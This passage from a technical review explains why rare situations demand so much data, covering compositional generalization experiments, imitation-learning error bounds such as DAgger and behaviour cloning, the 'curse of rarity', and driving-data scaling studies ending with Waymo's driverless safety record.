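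The argument applies to a learner whose only built-in assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes networks that also have the task's structure built in. In its theory, an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the dimension of the task rises. But if the answer is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few directions in the input, and the network consists of modules with the same structure, the data requirement does not depend on the dimension. This is the continuous version of learning factors separately. Earlier experiments had found that modular networks often fail to match their modules to those of the task, so Boopathy and colleagues devised a new learning rule to align them.

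### Concept frequency in image models

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) appeared to show that image models need exponentially more data in practice to keep improving at a steady rate. The study examined ten versions of CLIP, which matches images to text, and 24 models that generate images from text. It counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as a goldfish or a hat, occurred in five training datasets ranging from about 3 million to about 400 million image-text pairs. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples produced roughly the same gain. If one tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, adding 30 points takes a thousand times as many examples.

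The pattern persisted after Udandarao and colleagues cut a training set of 200 million images by removing the 50 million most similar to the test images, and it also appeared with purely synthetic training data. But "exponential" in their title refers to the data needed to raise accuracy on one concept, not to how data needs grow with the number of concepts or factors, so the study does not show that a broader task needs $v^k$ examples. The study also compares different concepts, and rare ones may be intrinsically harder. For example, an obscure aircraft variant is harder to identify than a dog.

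Later work supports the link between performance and concept frequency, but suggests that developers should also count the contexts in which a concept appears. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Wiedemer and colleagues as further evidence for the link. Its own analysis of LAION-400M, the largest dataset in the 2024 study, found that most noun-adjective pairings were missing. Even common words such as "tiny" and "seat" rarely or never occurred together. A concept can thus be frequent in the data but appear in few contexts, and experiments that vary the two separately suggest that the number of contexts matters more.

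### Experiments on new combinations

Uselis and colleagues trained networks to identify two properties of an image, such as its colour and shape, and withheld some combinations. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one training combination. Quadrupling the number of images barely helped; accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 per cent on new combinations. This is unsurprising, because if every red object is a square, more red squares can't show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. The networks saw three combinations, fewer than the minimum of five that the additive formula gives for this case.

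More varied combinations did help. When the training set included over 75 per cent of the possible combinations, most of the networks exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on the rest. In these networks, the representation of a red square was close to the sum of a representation for red and one for square. Uselis and colleagues proved that if this sum is exact, and the values' representations are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, that is 40 of the 400 combinations. So the linear law holds for a learner that already has the right representation, but networks trained from scratch needed training on most of the combinations to acquire one. Large pretrained models had partly acquired it. CLIP and DINOv2, another vision model, passed 90 per cent accuracy on some properties with two combinations per value but did much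 worse on others.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built artificial tasks by combining K modules from a stock of M, which gives on the order of $M^K$ tasks. They trained ordinary networks on a fraction of these, withholding as many as 99.9 per cent in some runs. The number of training tasks that a network needed to perform well on the rest grew much more slowly than the total. This is compatible with the apparently opposite conclusion that Uselis and colleagues reached about scale, because they added images of the same combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added distinct tasks. The choice of training tasks also mattered. Networks generalised poorly if a module never appeared, or if one group of modules never appeared with the rest.

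Their experiment is the most direct test of how data needs grow with the number of components, but its tasks share a simple structure by design, since each task adds up the weights of its modules. Many real judgements do not have this additive structure. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) notes that a model that only adds up a value for each component cannot learn context-dependent computations or judge whether two things are equivalent. For example, a car is driving the wrong way if its heading does not match the direction of its lane. Neither the heading nor the lane is evidence of this by itself, so a model cannot detect it by adding up their separate effects.

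Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, measured how data needs grow for language-model architectures. In their basic task, a random table turns two tokens into an intermediate result, and a second table combines this with a third token to give the answer. With n possible tokens there are n³ inputs, but the data needed for near-perfect accuracy on new combinations of familiar steps grew as $n^{2.26}$. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the possible inputs by eight and the data requirement by about 4.8. The exponent barely changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that a larger model would not have reduced the growth. Adding a third step raised the exponent to 2.58, while training the model to write down its intermediate results (chain of thought) lowered it to 1.76.

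Chang and colleagues also looked at why some new inputs were easier than others. A model can treat two pairs of opening tokens as interchangeable if it has seen them lead to the same answer in the same context. The model learned fastest where the data contained many such contexts. This gives some support, from a controlled experiment, for counting contexts. It also means a rare combination can lie within the range of the training data and still have too little supporting evidence.

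Performance collapsed when the second token affected the answer twice, once through the intermediate result and once directly. Two openings with the same intermediate result were then interchangeable only if they also shared that token. The models failed to generalise fully within the normal training time even when the data included nearly every possible combination, and writing out the intermediate result only partly solved the problem. One model reached 96 per cent after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had learned a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of the second token.

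### Robot instructions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a pairwise design in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. A simulated robot arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible instructions. They trained a controller on 16 instructions that together included every pair of values exactly once, and it succeeded on 78.2 per cent of the 48 instructions it had not seen. When they spread the same total number of demonstrations over all 64 instructions, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, so leaving out the 48 made almost no difference.

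Training on four instructions that contained every object, container and button once led to almost complete failure on the other 60. Seeing every value was therefore not enough, as in the experiment with colours and shapes. On a simpler task with objects and containers but no buttons, performance levelled off after training on about eight of the 16 instructions, so the robot did not need to see every pair. These results show that neither task required training on every combination. They don't establish how data needs grow, because the candidate growth laws give similar numbers with so few factors. For the three-part task, the additive formula gives 10 instructions and the pairwise design gives 16.

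Wang and colleagues then made the parts of the instruction depend on each other. The robot had to place two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second object's container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. With the number of training instructions fixed at 12, success on new instructions fell as the data included fewer pairings of the first object with the second container, and the robot more often put the first object in the container reserved for the second. A controller that saw only the current step generalised well when the steps were independent, but no amount of data could enable it to solve this task because it could not see the later step. Splitting a job into skills reduces the data requirement only if those skills are independent.

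In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, a ByteDance study on real robots, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided task variation into objects, actions and environments. They collected demonstrations for a few combinations, tested the robot on every combination and added data where it did worst. They report gains of more than 45 per cent with a fifth to a tenth as many demonstrations as were needed without this strategy. Each condition had only five trials, so the figures for individual combinations are rough.

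Xiao and colleagues also give a case in which recombination fails. A lamp can stand to the left or right of an object and point left or right. If the training data contains only the two arrangements in which the lamp points at the object, the robot has never seen the object in darkness, as it is in the other two. When they described the lighting by the direction of the shadow instead, the robot generalised to new combinations. The same physical variation can therefore require few examples or many, depending on whether the developer or the network finds factors that combine simply.

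### Whether rare failures share causes

Rare failures take less data to fix if many of them share a cause, and *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that many do. The paper distinguishes one-off failures, such as a single odd frame, from reproducible ones that recur across many variations of a scene. In one example, a detector seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it gives enough weight to a person. This could explain failures on pedestrians behind a car bonnet, in draped clothing or at the edge of the image, which look like unrelated edge cases. The paper concludes that the long tail is huge but "enumerable" with tools that can name such classes of failure.

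This seems to conflict with their theorem about noise, in which knowing the labels of some rare examples gives no information about the others. The two are compatible if each rare example in the theorem stands for a class of failures. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of classes and how their frequencies fall, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give neither. A developer could use the Good–Turing method to estimate how complete a list of classes is. Excluding one-off failures as noise would make the list look more complete than it is, because the first member of a rare class also looks like a one-off.

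Robot experiments offer some evidence that many failures can share a cause. The controller that Wang and colleagues trained on four instructions succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time on the other 60. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 instructions, its success rate rose to 54.7 per cent, far higher than that of a controller trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations. The original controller apparently had most of the skills already and failed because it could not select the right one for an unfamiliar instruction. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) describes a similar weakness in pretrained robot controllers, which follow visually prominent cues instead of the instruction. It recommends collecting more data on the factors that are scarce in the training set.

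### What makes the growth exponential

The data requirement can grow exponentially only if widening the task adds factors. Adding values to existing factors, such as a sixth type of weather, increases v in $v^k$ but leaves k the same. Even if every combination is a separate lesson, going from five values to six for all 10 factors multiplies the total by about six. Going from 10 factors to 20, with five values each, multiplies it by almost 10 million.

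How fast data needs grow also depends on how many old factors each new factor interacts with at once. If the right response never depends on more than two or three factors together, the number of effects to learn grows only as the square or cube of the number of factors. Growth becomes exponential if the size of the interacting groups rises with the number of factors, or if the learner cannot find the task's simpler structure. Because the second condition depends on the learner as much as on the task, ordinary and modular networks can need very different amounts of data for the same problem.

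A strict safety standard makes these conditions harder to avoid. In the example with 10 factors, a system that handles every scene with up to two unusual values still meets scenes with three or more 7 per cent of the time, and the experiments on pairs provide little evidence of how it would respond. None of those experiments measured how many factors interact in driving or housework, so the third premise remains unproven for those tasks.

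## Why rare situations are harder for controllers than for classifiers

A steering program's mistakes can make its next decision harder, a problem researchers call compounding error, whereas mislabelling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label. If the program steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from nearer the kerb. The people who recorded the training data mostly kept to the middle of the lane, so the data contains few such views and the program is more likely to misjudge this one. A second mistake takes the car further out, to a position that the data covers even less well.

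The estimates of unseen mass assume that the training data comes from the distribution the system will meet in use. Behaviour cloning breaks that assumption even on the same streets in the same weather, because the recordings contain situations produced by the expert's actions, but what the car meets in use depends on the learner's. A Good–Turing estimate from the recordings gives the chance that the expert will meet something new, which can be tiny even while the learner is drifting towards the kerb. More skilful experts can make the problem worse, since they seldom get into positions they have to recover from.

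### How far errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε:

$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon$$

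Until its first mistake, the learner is on a path that the expert might have taken, so the error rate ε applies, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε. After that mistake, the learner may be in a situation that the training data doesn't cover. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

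A classifier with an error rate of one in a thousand makes 0.1 mistakes on average when it labels 100 separate images. For a controller with the same error rate, the bound over a task of 100 steps is 10. Real tasks can come close to this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The paper's formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, 47 times the number expected from the training error rate.

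### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a controller on recordings of an expert performing the task. Then the controller performs the task while the expert states what it would have done in each situation. The engineers add these answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it and repeat. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the dataset will include examples of how to steer back. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, so that a poor controller does not spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach. At the end, the engineers keep the controller that performs best in validation.

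With enough rounds, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning. Steering half a metre off line is usually the recoverable kind of mistake, and driving into floodwater is not.

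The other term, ε_N, is the error rate of the best single controller on all the situations collected over N rounds. It can be higher than the original ε because the controller now has to match the expert in awkward positions as well as ordinary ones. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true when training a neural network's weights. The number of rounds must grow with uT, or with (uT)² when each round contains only a few runs. Ross and colleagues still found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

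Using DAgger in its pure form on a public road would mean letting an unfinished controller make mistakes in traffic. DAgger also addresses only part of the long tail. It collects situations that the learner causes, such as a bad position in the lane, but towed pickups and flooded roads still appear at their natural rate.

### When behaviour cloning does better than the bound

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many complete demonstrations a learner needs, and reached a more favourable answer. They analysed behaviour cloning with the log loss, which penalises a controller according to how little probability it gave to the action the expert took. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

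$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns than the expert, R is the range of the total reward for a whole run, |Π| is the number of candidate controllers and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows with T, but not with T².

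The proof compares whole runs. The learner and the expert visit the same situations until they first disagree, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. Bad candidates are therefore easier to detect with long demonstrations. A controller with a one in a thousand chance of disagreeing at each of 100 steps would disagree somewhere in about 10 per cent of the expert's runs, and the chance that 50 demonstrations would contain no disagreement is below 1 per cent.

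In Foster and colleagues' experiments, an imitator's performance at simulated walking and an Atari game did not get worse as the task got longer. Its performance did get worse with length when the task was to close sequences of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex expert.

The result depends on several conditions, most of which are harder to meet in the long tail. One of the candidate controllers must match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this by giving the imitator the same network design as the expert, but when the expert is a human driver, there is no guarantee that any candidate will match. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on some fraction of steps, the extra factor of T can return. The controller must also use the same weights at every step, as most do in practice. If the expert's behaviour is partly random and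 every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T².

R matters most for safety. If a late arrival counts as 1 and a crash is a million times as bad, R is at least a million, and keeping the expected shortfall small takes correspondingly more demonstrations. The bound also applies to the average over runs, so a controller can satisfy it by matching the expert on every ordinary trip and still fail on the rare dangerous one.

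Foster and colleagues also proved that for some sets of controllers, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on their result, even when mistakes are recoverable. In other cases it can help greatly. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but a wrong choice is easy to correct at the next step, so DAgger needs far less data than any method that must copy the first action from recordings. They expect such benefits in practice, citing ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving system, among other work.

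### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A chess program can choose exactly the move the expert chose, but a controller that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, however close it gets. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the favourable results therefore don't apply to such controllers, because those results count exact matches. They also prove that small errors can grow exponentially.

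The paper's main theorem concerns stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. Even for these systems, there are tasks on which a smooth, deterministic controller trained only on demonstrations has an error in use of at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

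The proof uses two systems that need different corrections for deviations in one particular direction. The expert never strays in that direction, so the demonstrations look identical. In a simplified version, one system multiplies a deviation x by 1.05 at each step, the other multiplies it by −1.05, and the controller adds k times x. Setting k = −1.05 cancels the deviation completely in the first system but multiplies it by −2.1 in the second, so it more than doubles in size at every step. No fixed k shrinks the deviation in both. The simplified systems are unstable if left alone. In the full proof, doing nothing would be safe but would not copy the expert.

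In simulations of this kind of system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random control inputs eventually beat every learned controller, because the system settled down on its own. They also found that during training, the controller's error in use rose while its error on held-out expert data fell, so a developer who watched only the held-out error would have thought the controller was improving.

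If the system is unstable, as when a robot balances on two legs, the error can grow by a factor of up to 2^T over T steps, or about a thousandfold in 10 steps. No method that relies on demonstrations alone can prevent this in the worst case. The theorem behind this result applies only to systems with enough dimensions, and like the one for stable systems, it describes deliberately difficult cases. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its performance did not get worse as the task got longer. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often errors grow this fast on roads or in kitchens.

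Simchowitz and colleagues also identify data that avoids the problem. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, for instance because someone added noise to the expert's actions, plain behaviour cloning has a bound that grows only in proportion to T. More recordings of the same flawless path would not help, because they contain no examples of states away from it.

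Another remedy is action chunking, in which the controller commits to several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, on the grounds that no change to the learning procedure alone can avoid the worst case. In its simulations, chunking prevented errors from growing exponentially, which the paper attributes to the system's own stability during each chunk. Chunking is risky in traffic, though, because a car that has committed to its next eight actions cannot react to a child who steps out during the second.

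### The curse of rarity

Compounding error involves situations that the learner itself causes. Dangers that come from the environment are hard to learn to handle because so little of the data covers them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem and argues that it affects every part of a self-driving system.

Suppose a fraction p of the samples contain a safety-critical event. Among N samples there will be about pN such events, and by ordinary sampling arithmetic an estimate of their frequency has a relative variance of

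$$\frac{p(1-p)/N}{p^2}\approx\frac{1}{pN}$$

As a system gets safer, each mile provides less evidence about its remaining faults. US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to an earlier version of Liu and Feng's article (2022). At that rate, we would expect 190 crashes in 100 million miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7 per cent (one standard error). A fleet ten times safer would have 19 crashes over the same distance, and the uncertainty would rise to 23 per cent.

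Ordinary examples make the problem worse by adding noise during training. Liu and Feng consider the case in which the gradients from ordinary examples average to zero, so only the rare events indicate which way to change the weights. They prove that, if gradients from both kinds of example are typically the same size, an estimate of that direction from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one that counts only the rare events.

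If all the rare events push in the same direction, the relative variance is about 1/(pN) when the ordinary examples are filtered out and 1/(p²N) when they are left in. If p is one in a million and N is 100 million, the noise is a tenth of the signal with filtering and 100 times the signal without it. The Mobileye calculation of how long a network takes to learn a rare case contains the same p² for the same reason.

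The variance is proportional to 1/p. Liu and Feng describe it as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity as the number of zeros in 1/p, so an event ten times less frequent counts as one unit rarer. They acknowledge that their assumptions fit best at the start of training, before the network has learned to handle ordinary driving.

They also argue that the real problem is rarity and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. That is right for estimating a crash rate, which depends only on how many crashes occur. The argument is less convincing for preventing crashes, because Koopman's calculation showed that the same failure rate is much harder to reduce when it has many separate causes.

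Filtering the data requires someone to decide which events are informative. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because a controller also has to learn from near misses how to avoid a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be useless if nothing dangerous happened until the last few seconds.

### Perception, prediction and planning

Developers of perception systems often compensate for rare object classes by giving them more weight. Liu and Feng report that such methods usually handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, whereas the imbalance in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to one. Danger may also arise only after several errors in a row. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame can recover in the next, but it may not brake if it misses the pedestrian in many consecutive frames. If errors were independent and occurred in 1 per cent of frames,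 about one frame in a million would begin a run of three errors. Real errors are probably less independent, since whatever causes an error in one frame is usually still present in the next.

Predicting what road users will do requires a precision that other tasks don't need. Liu and Feng compare an error of one in 10,000 in the estimated probability of a manoeuvre with dangerous events that occur once in a million. Suppose one pedestrian in a million at a certain kind of kerb steps out without looking. A model that estimates 101 in a million is off by only one in 10,000, but its estimate is 101 times the true rate, and a car that relied on it might brake for people who are just standing there. An estimate of zero would be even closer to the true rate, but the car would get no warning. Developers who use either model to simulate traffic will misjudge how safe their car is.

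Both problems affect planning. A controller trained by imitation has few demonstrations of dangerous situations to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that the reward gives little indication of which actions were risky. Simulators can produce dangerous events more often, but their models of other road users limit how accurate those events are. Engineers can also try to prove that a plan is safe under stated assumptions about what other road users will do. Liu and Feng object that cautious assumptions make the car drive too conservatively to be practical, while looser ones fail in safety-critical cases.

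A rare event can also start a compounding error. Suppose a fleet has recorded a few human drivers smoothly passing a badly towed vehicle. A controller trained on these recordings may change lanes at the right moment, but if it moves late and stops halfway across the line, it is in a position that none of the recordings contains. Extra examples of the event help the controller time the lane change, but the developer also needs examples of what to do after mistiming it.

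### Long tasks and recovery

Household and office jobs often consist of many steps, and small failure rates add up. If a robot has to complete 50 steps and each succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job 60.5 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes 95.1 per cent of the time. To finish 99 jobs in 100, it needs a success rate of about 99.98 per cent per step, or one failure in 5,000 steps.

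If step failures are not independent, a robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps may finish anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent of 50-step jobs. Failures may cluster, for example if the robot has trouble only with glass tables. At one extreme, all 50 steps fail in the same 1 per cent of homes, and the robot finishes 99 per cent of jobs. At the other, no two failures occur in the same job, so half of all jobs contain a failure.

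The calculation also treats every failure as final, which is too pessimistic when the robot can recover. If a robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of its steps notices and corrects nine failures in ten, only one step in 1,000 ends the job, and the robot finishes 95.1 per cent of the time. Driving usually works this way, because people continually make small steering errors and correct them before they matter.

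Recovery cannot help if the robot has dropped and broken a glass, or if it has put the wrong medicine in a box and does not notice. Where recovery is possible, the robot has to learn it, and flawless demonstrations contain no examples of it. For instance, a thousand recordings of people clearing a table without a slip do not show how to pick a fork up off the floor.

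## What more data has achieved in autonomous driving

Self-driving companies train their software on recorded miles and count driverless miles as evidence that it is safe. A recording of a skilled person driving through roadworks can improve the software, but it does not show how the software would have driven there. An uneventful driverless trip adds to the evidence of safety but may contain nothing new to the training data. A company can therefore have many recorded miles and few driverless miles, or the reverse.

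### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatality in each mile. Its chance of covering n miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

An evaluator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p needs a clean record so long that a car with rate p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. Setting $e^{-pn}$ equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

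$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it gives 275 million miles, the RAND figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes.

That distance assumes no deaths. With one death, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If its true death rate were 20 per cent lower than theirs, it would typically have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, too many to drive before the cars go on sale.

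The calculation does not take into account how the system was trained. A program written entirely by hand would need the same 275 million miles as one that had learned from a trillion miles. The calculation also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini puts it in a summary quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Software updates change the system, and expanding to a new city changes how it is used. A company that adds up miles across versions has to assume that the latest version is no worse than the earlier ones.

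### How prediction error falls with more driving data

Developers usually measure the effect of training data with open-loop tests. The software plans a path from a recorded scene, and the test measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The plan has no effect on what happens next, so the test cannot reveal compounding errors.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network at the chipmaker NVIDIA to turn a front-camera image into a path for the next three seconds. Their training sets doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured the error in the car's predicted position after three seconds, scaled it so that the worst result was 1, and fitted this curve, where h is the number of hours:

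$$\text{error}=0.543+1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

The exponent is steeper than Chinchilla's 0.28, yet the last doubling of the data reduced the error by only 2.6 per cent, because more data cannot reduce the constant term, 0.543. By 8,192 hours the error was already within 7 per cent of that constant. Naumann and colleagues estimated that cutting the error by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000.

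The floor in these figures, which makes more data look almost useless, depends partly on the network. A larger network matched the 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours. The curves also tended to underestimate how much data was needed. One fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the error that actually took 8,192. Lane changes, which made up 3 per cent of the data, improved more slowly than lane keeping, which made up 92 per cent.

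*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations, with the largest set amounting to more than 30,000 hours. The study, which involved the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found that the average distance from the expert's path fell in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. This exponent is not directly comparable with NVIDIA's because Zheng and colleagues did not subtract a floor. Leaving the floor in makes progress look slower, as it does with language models.

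The team gained much more by choosing which data to include. Holding the dataset's total size constant, they raised the number of demonstrations of one difficult type of merge onto a main road from 643 to 2,569, and the error on it fell by 23 per cent. Raising the number for one type of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 33 per cent. The merge took fewer than 2,000 extra demonstrations, but to get as many by random collection, the team would have had to quadruple a dataset of 2 million.

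Zheng and colleagues also tested transfer by withholding two of their 23 types of scene from training: steering around an obstacle at high speed and queuing to turn. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations of the other types did noticeably worse on these two than on similar scenes. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap nearly closed, and the model did better on the high-speed obstacles than on some scenes it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it learned from driving fast and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. Two types are a small sample, but transfer like this would make the tail shorter than one would estimate by counting situations.

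Waymo's study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used far more driving data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models received the positions of road users, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Because the models did not process camera images, the study provides little evidence about whether software can recognise a strange object.

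Prediction loss fell as a power of the compute used in training, again toward a constant that scaling did not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant comes from limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified description of the scene, but they can't rule out that people are unpredictable beyond that point. With ten times as much compute, the best results come from making the model about 4.3 times larger and using about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, which leaves more compute for training on data. The researchers tentatively explain this by noting that driving straight dominates the recordings, so a model needs many of them to cover less common kinds of driving.

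The same study offers a way to get more examples from each mile. Some models trained only on the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around Waymo's car, never on the car itself, and could still predict its path. Every 10 miles of observed driving were as useful for training as 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations. A fleet can therefore learn from the traffic around it. However, all the observed road users were near a Waymo car, so recordings from other vehicles might be less useful.

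### Whether better prediction gives better driving

In closed-loop tests the software's plan moves a simulated car, and here the studies disagree.

Naumann and colleagues measured how far their simulated car drove before it left the road. The distance rose as training data increased to 256 hours, then levelled off at around a kilometre, although open-loop error was still falling. Making part of the network larger did not help. They attribute part of the plateau to compounding error and suggest adding recovery data, as DAgger does. They tested only two highway scenarios with little traffic.

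Zheng and colleagues tested their models in 100 scenes reconstructed from real drives. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a later study with simulated traffic, found a similar pattern for imitation learning. Collisions and departures from the road levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

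Baniodeh and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they briefly retrained each model to plan for Waymo's car and ran it in 30-second simulated scenes. Some other road users in these scenes reacted to the car. The number of failed scenes kept falling as the computing used for training increased, but the range was too narrow to establish a power law.

| Study | Largest training set | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
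|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Error falls with exponent −0.188 | Safety gains slow after 200,000 to 700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Exponent about −0.4, above a floor | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Loss falls as a power of computing, above a floor | Failures keep falling with computing |

Baniodeh and colleagues say the results differ because earlier researchers compared models with different designs, whereas they themselves changed only the scale. But Zheng and colleagues also kept one design and still found no power law in closed loop, although the Waymo paper says they found one. The definition of failure may matter more. Waymo counted a scene as failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure resemblance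 to the human driver, whose behavior the models learned to reproduce. Waymo's result also does not isolate the effect of data, since the models grew along with the datasets.

None of these tests comes close to measuring failure rates as low as those that matter on the road. At the average speed in Waymo's data, a 30-second scene covers about a tenth of a mile. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, so on average one would appear in roughly 14 million randomly chosen scenes. Selecting difficult scenes helps, but someone has to decide in advance which scenes count as difficult.

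### Results on difficult clips

Waymo's collection of rare scenes, *WOD-E2E*, tries to measure the tail directly. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, of which 2,037 are for training. For each test clip, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model that stays close to one of these paths gets that path's score, which shrinks as the model moves away, down to a minimum of 4.

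Waymo adapted Gemini, Google's language model, to driving, and this starting model scored 7.14 on a similar internal test. Training on about 2,000 clips of rare scenes raised the score to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39. The rare clips helped, but no more than either of the other two changes. A dataset this small, spread over 11 categories, can contain only a few examples of any particular unusual event.

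The best described entry in the 2025 public challenge, Poutine, scored 7.99. It trained on Waymo's dataset and a second driving dataset, then underwent reinforcement learning with the raters' score as its reward. But extra data did not guarantee a better result. AutoVLA trained on three datasets and scored 7.56, while HMVLM used only Waymo's and scored 7.74. All three started from the same family of language models, so how each model was trained apparently mattered as much as the number of clips.

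An average of 8 is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model's driving is. Turning right when all three rated paths turn left still earns the minimum of 4, so a model that was perfect on two thirds of the clips and completely wrong on the rest would average 8. Because the test is open-loop, it does not show what would have happened if the car had followed the model's path.

### Waymo's driverless record

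The strongest evidence is Waymo's record on public roads. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, and that it was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The service has grown since then, reaching a monthly record of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

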